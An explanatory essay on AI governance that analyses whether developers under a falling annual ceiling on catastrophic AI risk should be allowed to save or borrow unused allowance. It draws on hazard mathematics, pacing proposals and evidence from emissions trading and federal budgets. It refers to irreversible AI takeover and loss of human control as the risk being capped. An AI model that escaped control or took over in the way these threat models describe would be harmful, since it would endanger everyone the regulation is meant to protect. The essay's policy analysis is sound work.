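# Saving and borrowing unused annual allowance for catastrophic AI risk

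## How an annual ceiling on catastrophic AI risk works, and what it means to carry allowance between years

An annual ceiling on catastrophic AI risk limits the probability that AI development will cause an irreversible disaster, such as permanent loss of human control over AI, in any one year. A regulator would set the limit, and outside experts would estimate how much of it each developer uses. The idea is still a proposal, part of a discussion that grew quickly in 2026 about "pacing" frontier AI, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. That summer more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

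A developer that ends a year below its annual risk limit may want to save the unused allowance for later, and one that needs more than its limit may want to borrow from next year's. Whether a regulator should permit either depends first on what the limit measures.

### Hazard, and why the ceiling falls

The ceiling applies to hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe strikes at a given moment, if it has not struck before then. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added from one year to the next. If two years each carry a 40% probability of catastrophe, the probability over both is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, rather than 80%, because the second year's risk matters only if the world gets through the first.

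Cumulative hazard (H) is hazard added up over a period. If the period is divided into n short slices, each with hazard H/n, the chance of getting through one slice without a catastrophe is about 1 − H/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − H/n)^n. This approaches e^(−H) as the slices get shorter, so the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. When H is small, the probability nearly equals the cumulative hazard, so a cumulative hazard of 1% gives a probability of 0.995%.

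So a regulator that wants to treat the ceiling as an amount a developer can use up, save or owe has to state it in hazard. The hazard permitted under one year's ceiling is called allowance.

The ceiling also has to fall over time. A constant ceiling of 0.1% a year allows a cumulative hazard of 1 over a thousand years, which is a 63% probability of catastrophe, and that probability keeps rising towards certainty. If the ceiling instead shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, its sum over all years is finite. The standard example from here on starts at 0.1% in year 1 and falls by 10% a year. Let T be the sum over all years. The ceilings after year 1 add up to 0.9T, because each is nine tenths of the one before, so T = 0.1% + 0.9T, which gives T = 0.1%/(1 − 0.9) = 1%.

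| Year | Ceiling for the year | Total allowed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000% | 0.1000% |
| 2 | 0.0900% | 0.1900% |
| 3 | 0.0810% | 0.2710% |
| 4 | 0.0729% | 0.3439% |
| 5 | 0.0656% | 0.4095% |
| 10 | 0.0387% | 0.6513% |
| 20 | 0.0135% | 0.8784% |

More than half of the all-time total falls in the first seven years. The allowances for any given year and all later years add up to ten times that year's ceiling.

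### Carrying allowance forward and back

Suppose the whole ceiling applies to a single developer. In year 1 it causes a hazard of 0.06% and leaves 0.04% unused. If the regulator permits banking, the developer carries the 0.04% forward and may cause 0.09% + 0.04% = 0.13% in year 2. The allowance it has saved is called its bank. If the developer wants to cause 0.13% in year 1 and borrowing is permitted, it takes the missing 0.03% from year 2, which lowers that year's ceiling to 0.06%. Either way, the two-year total is 0.19%, the sum of the two annual ceilings in the table.

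The terms "saving" and "borrowing" come from emissions trading, in which a regulator issues a limited number of permits to pollute each year. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how companies in such schemes save unused permits to cover excess emissions in a later year. A company that borrows uses a later year's permits early.

To write the rules as inequalities, let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the yearly allowances, and let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the hazard the developer causes in each year.

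- With neither banking nor borrowing, uₜ ≤ aₜ in every year t.
- With banking alone, u₁ + … + uₜ ≤ a₁ + … + aₜ for every t. A single year may exceed its own ceiling, but the running total may never exceed the running total of allowances.
- With unlimited borrowing as well, only the sum over all years has to stay within 1%. In principle a developer could use the entire 1% in year 1, provided that it caused no hazard ever again.

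Under each rule, a developer may cause at most 1% risk over all time, but the risk it actually causes can differ. If unused allowance lapses, the 0.04% left over in year 1 lowers the maximum all-time total to 0.96%. If the developer banks it, the total can still reach 1%. Banking doesn't change the limit that the regulator announced, but it permits more risk than a rule under which unused allowance lapses.

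Banking also differs from trading, which moves allowance between companies rather than between years within the same company. A regulator could permit either without the other.

### State hazard and step hazard

The figures of 0.06% and 0.13% have some basis in the two ways AI development produces hazard. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it grows with time. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable model, and it grows with the size of the advance. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and uses asteroids as an example of state risk. An impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. The danger of a step comes from the transition itself, and taking longer over it does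 not in general make it safer or more dangerous.

Gan combines state hazard and step hazard in one formula. If F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge, hazard at any moment is [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S). The h(F) term is state hazard, and the k(F) term is step hazard, which vanishes when the advance stops. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same factor. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard and does not change the step hazard of a given advance, unless the developer learns something useful about safety in the meantime.

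Suppose that running the current model for a year creates a 0.06% risk of catastrophe and that training its successor adds 0.07%. The developer cannot do both in year 1 under a 0.1% ceiling. If it waits, it uses 0.06% in year 1, saves the remaining 0.04%, and has enough allowance in year 2 for the 0.13% it needs. If it borrows, it trains the successor in year 1 and has enough allowance left in year 2 to run it. This assumes that the successor is no more dangerous to run than the old model, which is generous. If the regulator permits neither saving nor borrowing, the developer has to make the advance smaller, spread it over several years, or make it safer.

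A falling ceiling also limits state hazard. In year 6 the ceiling in the standard example is 0.059%, so a developer that only kept its old model running at 0.06% would be in breach. It couldn't comply by slowing down, because it has already stopped advancing. It would have to lower the model's hazard through safety research or tighter controls, or switch the model off.

### The monthly risk cap of the AI Futures Project

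The most developed proposal for a numerical limit is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026. It lists four options in rising order of difficulty:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate their own AI research;
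- a maximum level of risk.

The group thinks setting a maximum level of risk is probably the best regime, because the other three act on the pace of development, which is only a proxy for danger. It also thinks this regime is the hardest to carry out well.

Its example of such a limit is 1% existential risk per company per month. Several independent assessors, each with the access of an employee, would estimate the risk that a company will cause over a specific future period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The estimates have to be forecasts, since nobody can wait to measure an irreversible disaster after it happens. The allowance a developer uses is therefore also a forecast, as is any left over to save.

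The 1% figure is based on the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an example, the group supposes that this period would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The risk regime would lower that chance to about 40%. The group concludes that, with three frontier companies, the average is roughly 1% a month for each company.

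The group does not publish the calculation behind the figure of 1% a month, but it can be reconstructed. A probability of 40% is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51, and a third of that is 0.17 per company. At 1% a month, 0.17 lasts 17 months, close to the 18 months of the full-speed case. But the regime is supposed to slow development. If it added the year of delay that the group thinks the United States could accept before China caught up, the same 0.17 would have to cover 30 months, and the average would be about 0.6% a month, so the 1% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

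It is also an average. The AI Futures Project notes that the early part of the transition might carry less risk than the later part, so the maximum for any single month would have to be higher than the average. A cap set at the average would go partly unused in the early months and then be very restrictive in the more dangerous later ones.

However, raising the cap allows more total risk. If the regulator doubled it to 2% a month and three companies used all of it for 17 months, cumulative hazard would reach 1.02, which is a 64% probability of takeover instead of 40%. Banking could in principle allow more risk in later months without raising the total, because companies would use only the allowance left over from earlier months, but the AI Futures Project does not propose it.

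The group's figure is far looser than the standard example. One company allowed 1% a month could use in a single month all the risk that the standard example ever permits. The group calls its threshold enormously high and compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour. Gan, who built a model around the group's numbers, set his own ceiling at about 1.6% a month per company.

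### Allowances for compute

Two other proposals from 2026 borrow openly from emissions trading but ration computing power, or "compute". Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more efficient, cut its emissions and help smaller companies compete. In their scheme, a governing body gives each large company free "AI Allowances" each year, measured in units of electrical power. The allowances cover inference (running finished models for customers) but not training. A company's allocation is its output of computation multiplied by a benchmark for power used per operation and by an adjustment factor. If the adjustment factor is neutral, a company that needs a fifth less power per operation than the benchmark would have a fifth of its allowances left over. It could sell them to a less efficient competitor or bank them for future years.

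Under this scheme, leftover allowance changes behaviour even before anyone carries it forward, because companies can sell it. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company chooses the amount of computation x that best balances performance against a cost of a per operation, which is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly extra computation pays off. Once the company can sell unused allowance at a price b, each operation costs it a + b, and x falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). The scheme's rules include banking, but the calculation covers only one year and doesn't analyse banking's effects. The total allowance also isn't fixed, unlike in the standard example, because a company's allocation grows with its output.

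Joel Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, comes closer to catastrophic risk. He proposes that a regulator define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could trade. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier on each developer's permit requirement, so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme. Christoph gives no rule for permits left over at the end of a period.

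Compute is practical to ration because providers already meter and bill it. But Christoph warns against treating it as risk: "Compute is not harm". The same number of chips can answer customers' questions with a well-understood model or train a stronger one whose properties nobody knows.

Risk allowances and compute permits differ even more when allowance moves between years. A hazard of 0.01% is the same chance of catastrophe in year 1 and year 10, if the estimate is right, but the danger from a unit of compute changes over that time. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that a given amount of compute advances capability ten times as fast at the end of the transition as at the start. A compute permit saved early and used late would therefore advance capability much further, at a stage when each further gain is also more dangerous. Better safety knowledge might offset some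 or all of this added danger, but the permit doesn't guarantee that. A banking rule that works for compute therefore can't simply be copied to risk.

### Risk budgets without a calendar

Other papers treat AI risk as a budget but divide it among capabilities or components instead of years. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lets developers "spend" an overall quantity of risk and split it among capabilities, so a company that focuses on coding can assign more of its budget to the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk continuously, requires total risk to stay within a budget made up of separate maximums for datasets, hardware and models.

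The web page *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* is closer to the standard example. It describes a cap on the risk organisations take when they delegate work to AI systems, with tradable permits, and suggests that an organisation cut its own cap by 10% a year. Permits can move between organisations and between teams, but the page has no rule for moving them between years.

The measures that AI companies have agreed to or discussed are further from an annual ceiling. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its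 later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that a company would not cross such a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Because the limit sets a condition for going further rather than an amount of risk allowed each year, a company that stays well short of it for one year saves no allowance for the next.

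No published proposal appears to apply banking or borrowing to catastrophic AI risk. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal includes banking but covers other risks, and the AI Futures Project addresses catastrophic AI risk without banking. A regulator that combined the two would have four broad choices. Under free saving, a developer may bank all of its unused allowance and use it in any later year. Under borrowing, it may also use a later year's allowance now, in return for a lower ceiling in that later year. If the regulator permits neither, unused allowance lapses at the end of the year and developers cannot use later allowances early. Under limited saving, a developer may bank allowance only on conditions, such as a discount on what it carries forward, an expiry date, or a peak cap that limits the hazard in any single year regardless of how much allowance the developer has banked.

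## The case for saving unused allowance

A regulator that adopts the ceilings in the standard example accepts a total hazard of 1%. The argument for free saving is that the regulator then has little reason to care when a developer uses each part of that total, and some reason to prefer later use.

### Why moving risk to a later year leaves the total unchanged

If a developer causes hazards of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ over n years, the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is the product of the chances for each year:

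e^(−u₁) × e^(−u₂) × … × e^(−uₙ) = e^(−(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ))

The right-hand side contains only the sum. If the developer moves an amount d from year 1 to year 5, u₁ falls by d, u₅ rises by d, and the chance of survival stays the same. A developer that uses 0.06% in year 1 and 0.13% in year 2 creates the same two-year probability of catastrophe, 0.1898%, as one that uses its full allowance of 0.1% and then 0.09%.

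The equality is exact only because the ceiling is stated in terms of hazard rather than probability, but the difference is negligible for the small values in the standard example.

Models of carbon markets contain a similar result. *Emission impossible* (Aïd, Arduca and colleagues, 2025) models firms that may bank their permits. If two timetables for issuing permits add up to the same amount, they give a firm the same expected total to plan around. The case is arguably stronger for catastrophic risk than for pollution. A tonne of pollution can do more harm in one year than in another, for example if it comes on top of many others, whereas a given hazard means the same chance of disaster in any year.

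Saving unused allowance can only move risk later, so at the end of every year the chance of having survived so far is at least as high as if the developer had used its full allowance every year. For example, one developer might cause no hazard for three years and 0.3% in year 4, while another uses its full allowance every year. By the end of year 3, the first has created no risk and the second has created 0.271%. By the end of year 4, the totals are 0.3% and 0.344%.

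Banking looks better when compared with full use of the allowance than with a rule under which unused allowance lapses, because it permits more risk than that rule. But a regulator that wants a lower total can lower the ceilings. If it expects a fifth of all allowance to lapse and likes the resulting total of 0.8%, it can start at 0.08% instead of 0.1% and let developers save. It then knows the maximum in advance, however much developers leave unused. The drawback is a tighter limit in the first year. The equation also measures risk from the start of year 1, and it is less clear how much weight it should carry for people who have already lived through several of the years.

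### Steps too large for any single year

Suppose a training run would produce a much more capable model at a hazard of 0.3%, and the developer cannot usefully stop halfway. Separate annual ceilings would never allow this run, because the ceiling is 0.1% in year 1 and falls every year after that. With free saving, a developer that uses none of its allowance has 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 = 0.344% by year 4, enough for the run with 0.044% left over. After n years of saving everything, the developer has 1% × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). This formula gives the dates in the right-hand column below.

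| Hazard of the step | When separate ceilings permit it | When free saving permits it, if the developer uses nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Years 1 to 7 | From year 1 |
| 0.1% | Year 1 only | From year 1 |
| 0.3% | Never | From year 4 |
| 0.5% | Never | From year 7 |
| 0.9% | Never | From year 22 |
| 1% | Never | Never |

The top row shows that separate ceilings can have the side effect of encouraging a developer to take a step early. A step of 0.05% is legal until year 7, when the ceiling is 0.053%, and illegal from year 8, when it is 0.048%. A developer that would like to wait until year 10 will lose the step altogether if it can't make it safer by then. With free saving, the developer can wait, because the allowance it leaves unused in year 7 is still available in year 10.

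Separate annual ceilings also make a project's legality depend on its start date. Suppose the ceiling is 0.09% a year and a twelve-month project has a total hazard of 0.18%, spread evenly. If it starts in July of year 1, half of the hazard falls in each year and the project is legal. If it starts in January of year 2, all of the hazard falls in that year and the project is illegal, although it is no more dangerous. A developer that had saved its year 1 allowance could legally start in January.

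The strength of this argument depends on whether large steps are indivisible. In Gan's formula for hazard, capability advances smoothly, and the step hazard of an advance is the same however long the developer takes over it. A developer in that model could spread the 0.3% over four years as 0.1%, 0.09%, 0.081% and 0.029%. It would finish in year 4, the same year in which a developer with a bank could make the whole advance at once, so it would have no need to save. The argument therefore applies only to advances that can't be split up, such as a training run whose dangerous abilities appear together, or a decision to hand a company's AI research over to a new model.

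Separate annual ceilings block a single 0.3% step, as a regulator might prefer, but they permit the same 0.3% risk if it is spread over several years. They therefore restrict only the timing of the risk and don't rule out the final model as too dangerous to build.

The year 4 date assumes that a developer uses none of its allowance for three years, which no frontier developer does. The state hazard of the models it operates uses part of each year's allowance, and it can save only what remains. The developer from the earlier example, which causes 0.06% a year by running its current model, saves 0.04% in year 1, 0.03% in year 2 and steadily less after that. Its bank peaks at about 0.11% in year 5 and then shrinks, because the ceiling is below 0.06% from year 6. It never has enough allowance for the 0.3% run. With an operating hazard of 0.03% a year, the run becomes possible in year 7, but at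 0.04% it never does.

The objection is right about the amounts. Free saving would permit far less than the table suggests, and it might permit no large step at all for a developer with risky models in service. But a developer can reduce its operating hazard. If the developer at 0.06% improves its controls enough to cut that hazard by 10% a year, its saved allowance reaches 0.3% in year 14. With cuts of 20% a year, it gets there in year 8. Making its current models safer therefore lets the developer release a new one sooner. Where unused allowance lapses, a developer already below its ceiling gets no regulatory benefit from making its current models safer.

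### What happens to an allowance that is about to lapse

A developer with an unused allowance of 0.04% in December that it cannot save may look for a way to use it. It could bring forward a release or relax an expensive safeguard until the new year. The regulator would see full compliance, even though the added risk would bring very little benefit.

Nobody has observed this with AI risk, but there is good evidence from public spending. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied US federal agencies, which generally have to commit their annual budgets by 30 September or lose them. In their explanation, an agency holds money back as a reserve because it doesn't know what needs will arise later in the year. If the needs don't arise, the agency spends the reserve before it expires on projects worth less than they cost the public.

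Liebman and Mahoney tested this on 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies made 8.7% of their contract spending in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The surge appeared in all the major agencies. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the researchers that every 30 September at 9 p.m., when the year had ended in the east, someone called to ask whether the office could use more money in the three hours it had left. Consistent with this account, spending on contracts below $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the year.

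The researchers measured quality using ratings of 686 large federal IT projects worth $130 billion. The ratings combine cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published article, about 26% of projects begun in the last week received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% of projects begun earlier. The odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for the last-week projects. In an earlier working-paper version of the study, the difference came from the information officers' assessments, and the cost and punctuality scores did not differ significantly. The officers' assessments cover more than the other two scores, but they are the most subjective part of the rating.

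One agency, the Department of Justice, has had an exemption since 1992 that lets it move some unused money into a fund for IT and related projects, where it stays available for up to five years. Liebman and Mahoney found that the department made only 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, against 12.1% at other agencies. The exemption didn't cover its other spending, and 9.3% of that came in the last week, slightly more than the 8.5% elsewhere. It is therefore unlikely that the department was just better managed. There is much less evidence on quality, because the department began only one of its 15 rated projects in the last week. That project received the department's highest score.

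In the online appendix to their 2017 article, Liebman and Mahoney also simulate letting every agency roll money over. They estimate that Congress could then cut budgets by 13% without reducing the value that agencies get from them. This depends on Congress leaving the savings alone, because an agency has no reason to save if its next budget is cut by whatever it carries over. Their model also supports letting agencies keep everything they save, since an agency that keeps only part of its savings still has a reason to spend some money on projects worth less than they cost.

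AI developers differ from federal agencies in ways that probably weaken the effect. An agency gains something from almost any purchase, while risk is only a by-product of things a developer wants to do for other reasons. A large training run is expensive and takes months to prepare, so a company is unlikely to start one in December just because it has allowance left. Similarly, in the federal data, year-end spending rose very little for weapons systems, which are planned far ahead, but rose sharply for building maintenance and office equipment. The closest equivalents to those quick purchases at an AI company are the safeguards it can relax quickly. Closer monitoring of a model takes staff time and computing power, and a developer that can't save its allowance gives up no future allowance by relaxing that monitoring until it reaches the risk ceiling.

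The condition about Congress applies to AI as well. A developer will save only if it expects the regulator to honour its saved allowance. If the regulator responds to a cautious year by lowering the next ceiling, reasoning that the developer can manage with less, caution will reduce the developer's future allowance, so it will make sure to use its full allowance each year.

### Why companies cut early when they can save

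Emissions trading offers a more direct test of whether a right to save makes companies more cautious at the start. The basic theory comes from *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996). In this model, a company decides at every moment how much to emit, how many permits to buy or sell, and how many to hold. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost over time, discounting future costs at the interest rate.

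The argument depends on each further reduction costing more than the last. A power company might begin by buying slightly cleaner coal and end by installing equipment that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The company therefore saves money by evening out its cuts instead of making a small one in one year and a very large one in another. It keeps shifting cuts from expensive years to cheap ones until the last unit cut costs the same in both, after allowing for interest. The price of a permit then rises at the rate of interest while companies hold saved permits. Borrowing would also let them shift cuts from early years to later ones. Without it, a company that would like to do this has to meet each year's limit as it comes, and the price may rise more slowly.

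The same reasoning applies to hazard. Suppose an unregulated developer would cause a hazard of 0.12% a year, and the ceiling is 0.1% in year 1 and about 0.04% in year 10. Without saving, the developer has to cut 0.02 percentage points in year 1 and 0.08 in year 10. Let the cost of a cut be the square of its size in hundredths of a percentage point. The two cuts then cost 2² + 8² = 68. If the developer instead cuts 0.05 points in each year, saving 0.03 points of allowance in year 1 to use in year 10, the total reduction is the same but the cost falls to 5² + 5² = 50. Interest makes early cuts somewhat less attractive. At 4% a year over nine years, the cheapest plan is to cut about 0.041 points in year 1 and 0.059 in year 10, so the developer still cuts about twice as much as required in year 1.

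The example assumes that the unregulated hazard stays constant. If it rises as models become more capable, which the AI Futures Project considers likely for at least part of the transition, later cuts become harder and the developer has more reason to save. If safety research makes the hazard fall faster than the ceiling, later cuts become easy, and the developer has no reason to save and would rather borrow.

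Real markets work less smoothly than the one in Rubin's model. Using records from the EU's carbon market, Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* that about 37% of regulated operators made no trades in a given year, although the theory predicts that most would gain from trading. Obstacles to trading matter less for banking, because a company can save its own allowance without finding a buyer or agreeing a price. This is useful in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

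### The sulphur bank in the United States

The best-documented test is the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants through allowances that each cover one ton. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered mainly the largest coal-fired plants. The second phase began in 2000, adding thousands of smaller and cleaner units and setting a much stricter limit. Companies could save allowances without restriction but could not borrow, so the rules closely resembled free saving for AI risk.

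*The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) estimates that the plants in the first phase would have emitted about 48 million tons over the five years without the programme. The limit was 38 million, so they had to cut 10 million tons, but they cut about 21 million. By the end of 1999 they had saved 11.65 million allowances, which was 30% of those issued and more than the government issued for the following year.

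The table combines year-by-year figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) progress report on 2006, *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2015), with those in EPA's later report on 2009. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Allowances issued | Tons emitted | Bank at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1999 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2000 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| 2002 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
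| 2005 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 2006 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| 2009 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 12.3 |

When the stricter limit arrived, companies used their saved allowances slowly. In 2000 they drew 1.3 million allowances from a bank of 11.7 million, and their emissions exceeded the number of new allowances by only 12%. Emissions in the table jump between 1999 and 2000 because more units joined the programme. If those units are counted in both years, emissions fell from 12.5 to 11.2 million tons. The bank took six years to shrink by about half. Then it grew again, as companies expected tighter limits under a new federal rule that would let them use their saved allowances.

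Many observers, including Ellerman and Montero, at first thought that companies were saving too much. Ellerman and Montero built a model of cost-minimising banking similar to Rubin's and compared its predictions with the actual bank. Up to 1999 the bank closely matched the model's predictions for companies that discounted the future at 4% a year and expected their unregulated emissions to grow by 0.65% a year, both reasonable figures for the time. From 2000 to 2002 companies used about a quarter less of the bank than the model predicts at the interest rates of those years. Ellerman and Montero think the most likely explanation is that companies had come to expect higher unregulated emissions or stricter limits, either of which would make saved allowances more valuable.

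Banking was only one cause of the early cuts. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper in the Midwest, and some companies had committed to cleaning equipment before they learned how cheap allowances would be. But a company that couldn't save allowances would have had little reason to cut twice as much as the law required. The programme also gave companies an unusually strong incentive to save, because they knew years in advance that the limit would tighten sharply in 2000. A ceiling that falls by 10% a year gives a weaker incentive, but it continues every year.

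For AI risk, an early reduction of this kind has an extra benefit, because postponing a catastrophe is valuable even if its probability stays the same. If a developer moves a hazard of 0.04% from year 1 to year 10, the catastrophe, if it happens, comes nine years later. Averaged over all outcomes, this gives every person alive an extra 0.0036 years, or a little over a day. The delay can also lower the risk. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces step hazard, so a run that would have needed 0.3% in year 1 might need 0.2% by year 4. A developer that had saved for the run would then have some of its bank left over, and might never use it.

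### The European allowances that expired

The first phase of the EU's carbon market, a pilot that ran from 2005 to 2007, shows what can happen when companies can't save allowances across a deadline. Companies could carry allowances from one year to the next within the phase, but not into the second phase, which began in 2008.

In spring 2006 the first verified emissions figures showed that companies had emitted less than their allowances permitted. The price of an allowance, which had reached about €30 a tonne, fell by more than half within weeks. The surplus remained as the end of the first phase approached, and by late 2007 an allowance cost a few cents. Contracts for second-phase allowances were trading at more than €20 at the time. An allowance from either phase covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, but those from the first phase were about to expire.

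The surplus came from over-generous allocation, but it was worthless because companies could not save it. A company that could cut a tonne of emissions for €5 in late 2007 had no financial reason to, even though the same cut would be worth four times that a few months later. If the rules had allowed saving, companies would have compared the cost of cutting with the 2008 price, and many would have cut early.

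The bar did protect the second phase, since every surplus allowance carried into it would have permitted another tonne of emissions after 2008. The EU allowed saving from the second phase onwards, and eventually had to create a reserve to absorb part of the surplus that built up. But the bar also removed any incentive to cut emissions further in 2007. An AI developer comfortably below its risk ceiling likewise has no incentive to reduce risk further if its unused allowance lapses in December, because more caution costs it money this year and earns it nothing the next.

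## The case for borrowing from later years, and the problem of repayment

Saving only helps a developer that can wait. In year 1 no developer has saved any allowance, and one whose current models use up most of each year's ceiling may never build up a reserve. Borrowing from later years would let such a developer go ahead at once.

### A risky step that lowers later risk

The best argument for borrowing is that a dangerous advance may produce tools that make later work safer. Suppose a developer's current model causes a hazard of 0.06% a year and its next step carries 0.3%. Under free saving, it can never save enough allowance to take the step unless it finds some other way to make its operations safer. But suppose the new model would improve safety research and monitoring enough to cut the operating hazard to 0.012% a year. If the regulator permits borrowing, the developer takes the step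 in year 1 and causes 0.36% in total, of which it owes 0.26%. In each later year it uses 0.012% and puts the rest of its allowance towards the debt. By the end of year 5 it has repaid the debt, having caused 0.408% in total, just below the 0.4095% that the first five ceilings add up to.

The AI Futures Project partly supports this argument. It thinks that time with more capable AI systems is worth more than time with weaker ones, because more capable systems can help with safety research and with improving institutions. However, it wants companies to advance when they have a strong safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the advance is safe. A developer that needs to borrow has already failed the test set by its annual ceiling.

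In the worst case for repayment, the developer keeps to its normal ceilings after year 1 and never repays anything. A regulator would then have to be more than about 76% sure that the tools will work for the step to lower total hazard by year 11. If the developer skips the step, or takes it and gets no useful tools, it causes 0.517% of hazard in years 2 to 11, made up of 0.06% a year until year 5 and then as much as the falling ceiling allows. With the tools, it causes only 0.12%. The tools therefore prevent 0.397%, while the step itself adds 0.3%, so the threshold is 0.3/0.397. Over all time, the threshold is about 62%.

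Those odds are not absurd, but the assessors would have to forecast how dangerous the step is and how useful a model that nobody has built would be, and much of their information would come from the developer that wants the loan. If they were confident of the answer, the regulator could raise the ceiling for that year instead. The advantage of a loan is that the developer shares the risk that the model will disappoint, because without the tools it has to repay while still running its old, more dangerous operations.

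### Rivals, and ceilings that governments might drop

Borrowing may also look attractive when a less careful rival is about to overtake a careful developer. Suppose the careful developer can take the next step at a hazard of 0.3%, while the rival, which is outside the regulator's reach, would take it at 1%. If moving first stops the rival from taking the step, perhaps because the careful developer shares its safer methods, borrowing lowers total hazard by 0.7 percentage points. If the rival still takes the step a few months later, the total is 1.3% instead of 1%.

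The argument is weak for two developers under the same regulator, since the ceiling limits both. It applies mostly to competition between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months. It also thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms Americans discovered, so an American company that speeds up also helps the rivals that copy it.

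In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and research speed depends increasingly on compute as AI systems do more of the research. If that is right, American developers would seldom need to borrow allowance from later years to stay ahead.

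Repayment also works against the purpose of borrowing. A developer that borrows to protect a lead of four to eight months will probably lose that lead if it then repays by spending two years causing almost no risk. It therefore has an unusually strong reason to ask for more time when repayment is due.

Borrowing could also help keep the ceiling in place. A government may give up on a limit that leaves no room for emergencies, and abandoning it could do far more damage than a few bad loans. Suppose dropping the ceiling would add 10 percentage points of hazard. A loan of 0.2 percentage points adds at most that much hazard, even if the borrower never repays. The loan is then worth granting if it lowers the chance of the government dropping the ceiling by more than two percentage points.

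Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives a reason to worry about such a collapse. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, and "dry tinder" is the computing power that builds up during the slowdown without being used for AI development. If the agreement broke down, developers could turn all of it to AI research at once, and the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. Forethought adds that this matters less to someone who already expects disaster than to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%. Compute could build up in a similar way under an annual ceiling that held developers back for years, which is an argument for some kind of relief, though not necessarily a loan.

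### Relief without repayment

The AI Futures Project's August proposal includes relief of this kind. The group suggests setting the risk threshold at a level the US could achieve on its own, and says that "if China accelerates, we could relax the risk threshold". It also argues that pacing at home would not let China win, because "the US can speed up again to stay ahead". American companies would not make up for the extra risk later in either case. They would have no obvious way to do so, because a limit of 1% a month has no fixed total from which a regulator could subtract a loan.

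By late November the group was recommending other measures for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

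In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, Lifland thinks the US should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This would again be relief without repayment, because China's speed would determine how fast the US went, and no slower period would follow to make up for it.

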